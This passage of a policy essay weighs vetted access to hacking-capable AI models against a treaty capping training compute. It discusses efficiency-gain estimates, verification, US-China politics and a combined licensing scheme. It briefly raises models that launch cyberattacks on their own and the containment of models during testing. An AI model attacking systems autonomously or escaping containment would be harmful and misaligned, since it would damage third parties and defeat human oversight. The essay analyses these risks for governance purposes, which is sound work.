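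More computation during use can compensate for less during training. A model can reason for longer or make many attempts at the same exploit, and a cap on training compute doesn't count that computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation during use could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. The gains have limits, however. A model as weak as GPT-4 might not be able to use 100,000 times its normal computation well.

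Scher and colleagues agree that a limit on ability would be better than a limit on compute. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they can be tested only once the model exists. That is a good reason to limit compute if the aim is to prevent a model from being made. This uncertainty also explains why they want such a low limit, since they would rather block many harmless models than miss a dangerous one.

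### Efficiency gains and the life of a cap

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute, through better algorithms and better data. A capability that is out of reach under a cap today may fit under it in a few years. If the capability first needs C FLOP, the cap is K, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the capability fits after

t = ln(C / K) / ln(r)

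years. Suppose that the first model with a particular hacking ability needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an assumption, because there is no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) says that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. With a cap of 10^25, the compute needed has to fall by a factor of 50.

Estimates of r vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found a rate of about 3 for the initial training of language models between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that r is between 2 and 50.

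MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach each level of ability fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels the author considered most informative was 60-fold.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Who gives it | Years until the capability fits under 10^25 FLOP | Years until it fits under 10^24 FLOP |
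|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 16 times | MIRI, middle result | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.0 | 1.5 |

On these figures, a fixed cap at 10^25 would delay the capability by one to four years. Four years would be very valuable to a volunteer project with a long list of unpatched flaws, but one year is not much longer than the head start Anthropic expected from vetted access.

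MIRI proposes lowering the limit as training becomes more efficient. That is manageable if efficiency triples each year, since the limit would fall from 10^25 operations to about 4 × 10^23 over three years. If efficiency grew 60-fold each year, the limit would fall below 3 × 10^21 in two years, an amount of training that sixteen H100s at full speed can do in about two days. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers.

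The draft agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Those proposing the ban admit that it is controversial and "normally a bad idea". To enforce it, governments would track and interview researchers. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a new training method can fit in a short document, so compliance with this ban would be much harder to verify than the number of chips.

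#### Would a cap slow the gains too?

Some evidence suggests that efficiency gains themselves depend on large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave the same benefit at every scale, and together these raised training efficiency less than tenfold.

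If this pattern holds, part of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at increasing scale. Developers under a cap couldn't do that, so the cap might stay effective longer than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this with a review of past research, which found that the most important advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

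Gundlach and colleagues ran only tiny experiments, however. Epoch AI notes that they used at most 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times as large. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily.

Distillation from existing models could also help developers get around a cap. In one early case, the copy kept 97% of the original's ability using 3% of the compute. A cap that began now would probably become less effective faster than one that had begun before anyone trained models like Astra and Mythos 5, because those models would be available to copy.

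Even a cap that erodes slows progress while it lasts. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the combined gain is 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one, so the same improvement would take about two and a half times as long under the cap. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year, it would take only 1.4 times as long, because compute then contributes a much smaller share of the progress.

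### What defenders would lose and attackers would keep

A cap on training compute can't separate defensive skill from offensive skill, or either from the general coding ability that programmers and scientists want. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with about 30 that MIRI counted in 2025. A cap at that level would prevent most of the additional models, few of which are likely to be built mainly for security work.

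Defenders would also lose access to future models that could find flaws earlier ones missed, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox, but attackers wouldn't get new models either. If a cap began today and held, vetted defenders would have GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5, while criminals would mostly have GLM-5.3 and whatever they could build from it. Vetted defenders could then work through their lists of flaws without a stronger open-weight model arriving a few months later. They would be better off than in the current race, but defenders without access would be stuck with the same tools as the criminals.

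Existing models are the weakest point in the case for a cap. The drafters concede that nobody can stop people from using open weights, and try only to prevent large modifications. Barnett would let people keep using existing models freely because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. But his paper appeared in August, and on 1 September OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating. If governments decided that Astra was dangerous enough, they would have to monitor the use of models as well as training, down to quite small clusters. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult.

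A cap wouldn't protect the closed models' weights from theft either. A state that couldn't lawfully train a model like OpenAI's Astra would have more reason to steal Astra's weights. The developers would still need strong security, containment during tests, and some way to decide who could use the models.

### Whether states would join

The political prospects for a limit on training compute are currently poor. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) explains that the dialogue the United States and China agreed to in September has no means of verification or enforcement.

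The American public is more supportive of slowing down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But people who want slower development may not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

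China has its own reason to refuse. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, as a freeze at today's level would. MIRI's draft addresses this with a limit far below the frontier, which would apply equally to both countries' new models, but MIRI acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead. MIRI also thinks that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

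Supporters of a treaty point to the START agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This precedent gives some reason to expect that rivals would accept inspections, but less reason to expect that inspectors would find hidden violations. A secret facility with 800 H100s, which would have cost roughly $25 million, could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in about a year. Governments may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres.

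For countries that refuse or cheat, the draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, it permits cyber or military attacks on the facilities concerned, so the agreement would reduce one source of cyberattacks but could give others a legal basis. Its authors believe the threat of attack would deter violations, and they have tried to limit attacks by requiring that they be necessary and narrowly aimed.

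MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all of this at once. In its proposed first stage, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking the chips within their borders. They would later notify each other of major training runs, test inspection methods and negotiate limits. The early steps would be useful even without the later ones, because governments could use a chip inventory to enforce other rules on large developers.

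### The two policies compared

| | Vetted access | Training-compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Makes the best closed models harder to get, but has no effect on open-weight ones | Leaves criminals the models they already have, but delays stronger ones |
| States | Slows front companies a little; does nothing about theft or a state's own training | Could limit member states if inspectors find hidden chips; needs pressure or force against the rest |
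| Open-weight models | No control after release | Prevents new models above the limit, but not the use or cheap modification of old ones |
| Models acting on their own | Very little, because the danger begins before any customer has access | Delays more capable models; existing ones still need containment |
| Cost to defenders | Applications, delays and mistaken refusals, with many people left out | No stronger models for anyone, but existing tools remain |
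| Ease of verification | Companies can check identity but not intent, and outsiders can't measure the abuse they miss | Chips and data centres are physical evidence, but research and small linked clusters are hard to check |
| Current status | Running since February 2026 | No government has agreed to it |

A limit on training compute would work better against the two threats that vetted access handles worst, open-weight models and models that attack on their own. But it would cover only future models, and it depends on a treaty that the American government rejects. Vetted access is much weaker, but a company can start it at any time, and it is the only one of the two that affects who uses Astra now.

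### Combining them

Governments could make access rules a condition for large training runs. A developer that wanted to exceed 10^25 FLOP would first have to show that it could protect the weights, isolate the model during tests and vet users of the model's strongest hacking capabilities. It would also have to agree not to publish the weights until an outside body had tested the model. Inspectors could examine copies of the model during training and stop the run if its hacking skill exceeded what the safeguards could handle. MIRI's draft has a similar provision for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

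This plan uses compute to decide which models need attention, as Heim and Koessler recommended. Careful developers could continue their work, so defenders would still get better tools. The rules would also apply to developers that now have no access program, including those that publish their models' weights. A common legal minimum, at least where governments enforced it, would give OpenAI less reason to relax its own requirements in response to a careless competitor.

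The rules would still not cover small models built for hacking, and they would miss more of them each year as training became cheaper. A regulator would also need enough skilled staff to inspect the models that were covered. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, about half the number above 10^25. A higher threshold would let inspectors examine each model more thoroughly, but it would miss more of the dangerous ones.

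Another way to combine the two policies is to cap training compute temporarily while repairs catch up. At the invented repair rate of 15% a month used earlier, a year's pause would leave 14% of the serious flaws open. Defenders could work through the year without a much better model producing a new list of flaws, which would mean starting again. During the pause, vetting would determine who could use the strongest existing models, and the developers could use some of their idle training capacity to find and patch flaws.

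The level of a temporary cap matters as much as its length. If governments froze training at today's frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop, but open-weight developers could continue until they caught up. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the gap in hacking skill between open-weight and frontier models as real but narrowing, and AISI put it at 4 to 7 months. A year-long freeze could therefore erase the defenders' lead. To preserve it, governments would have to set the limit below open-weight developers' current level or forbid them to publish stronger models during the pause.

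Lifting the cap all at once would also be risky. Factories would have kept making chips, so after a year developers might be able to start training runs five times as large as before, with better algorithms. Governments could instead raise the limit in steps, making each step depend on how many of the known serious flaws users had patched.
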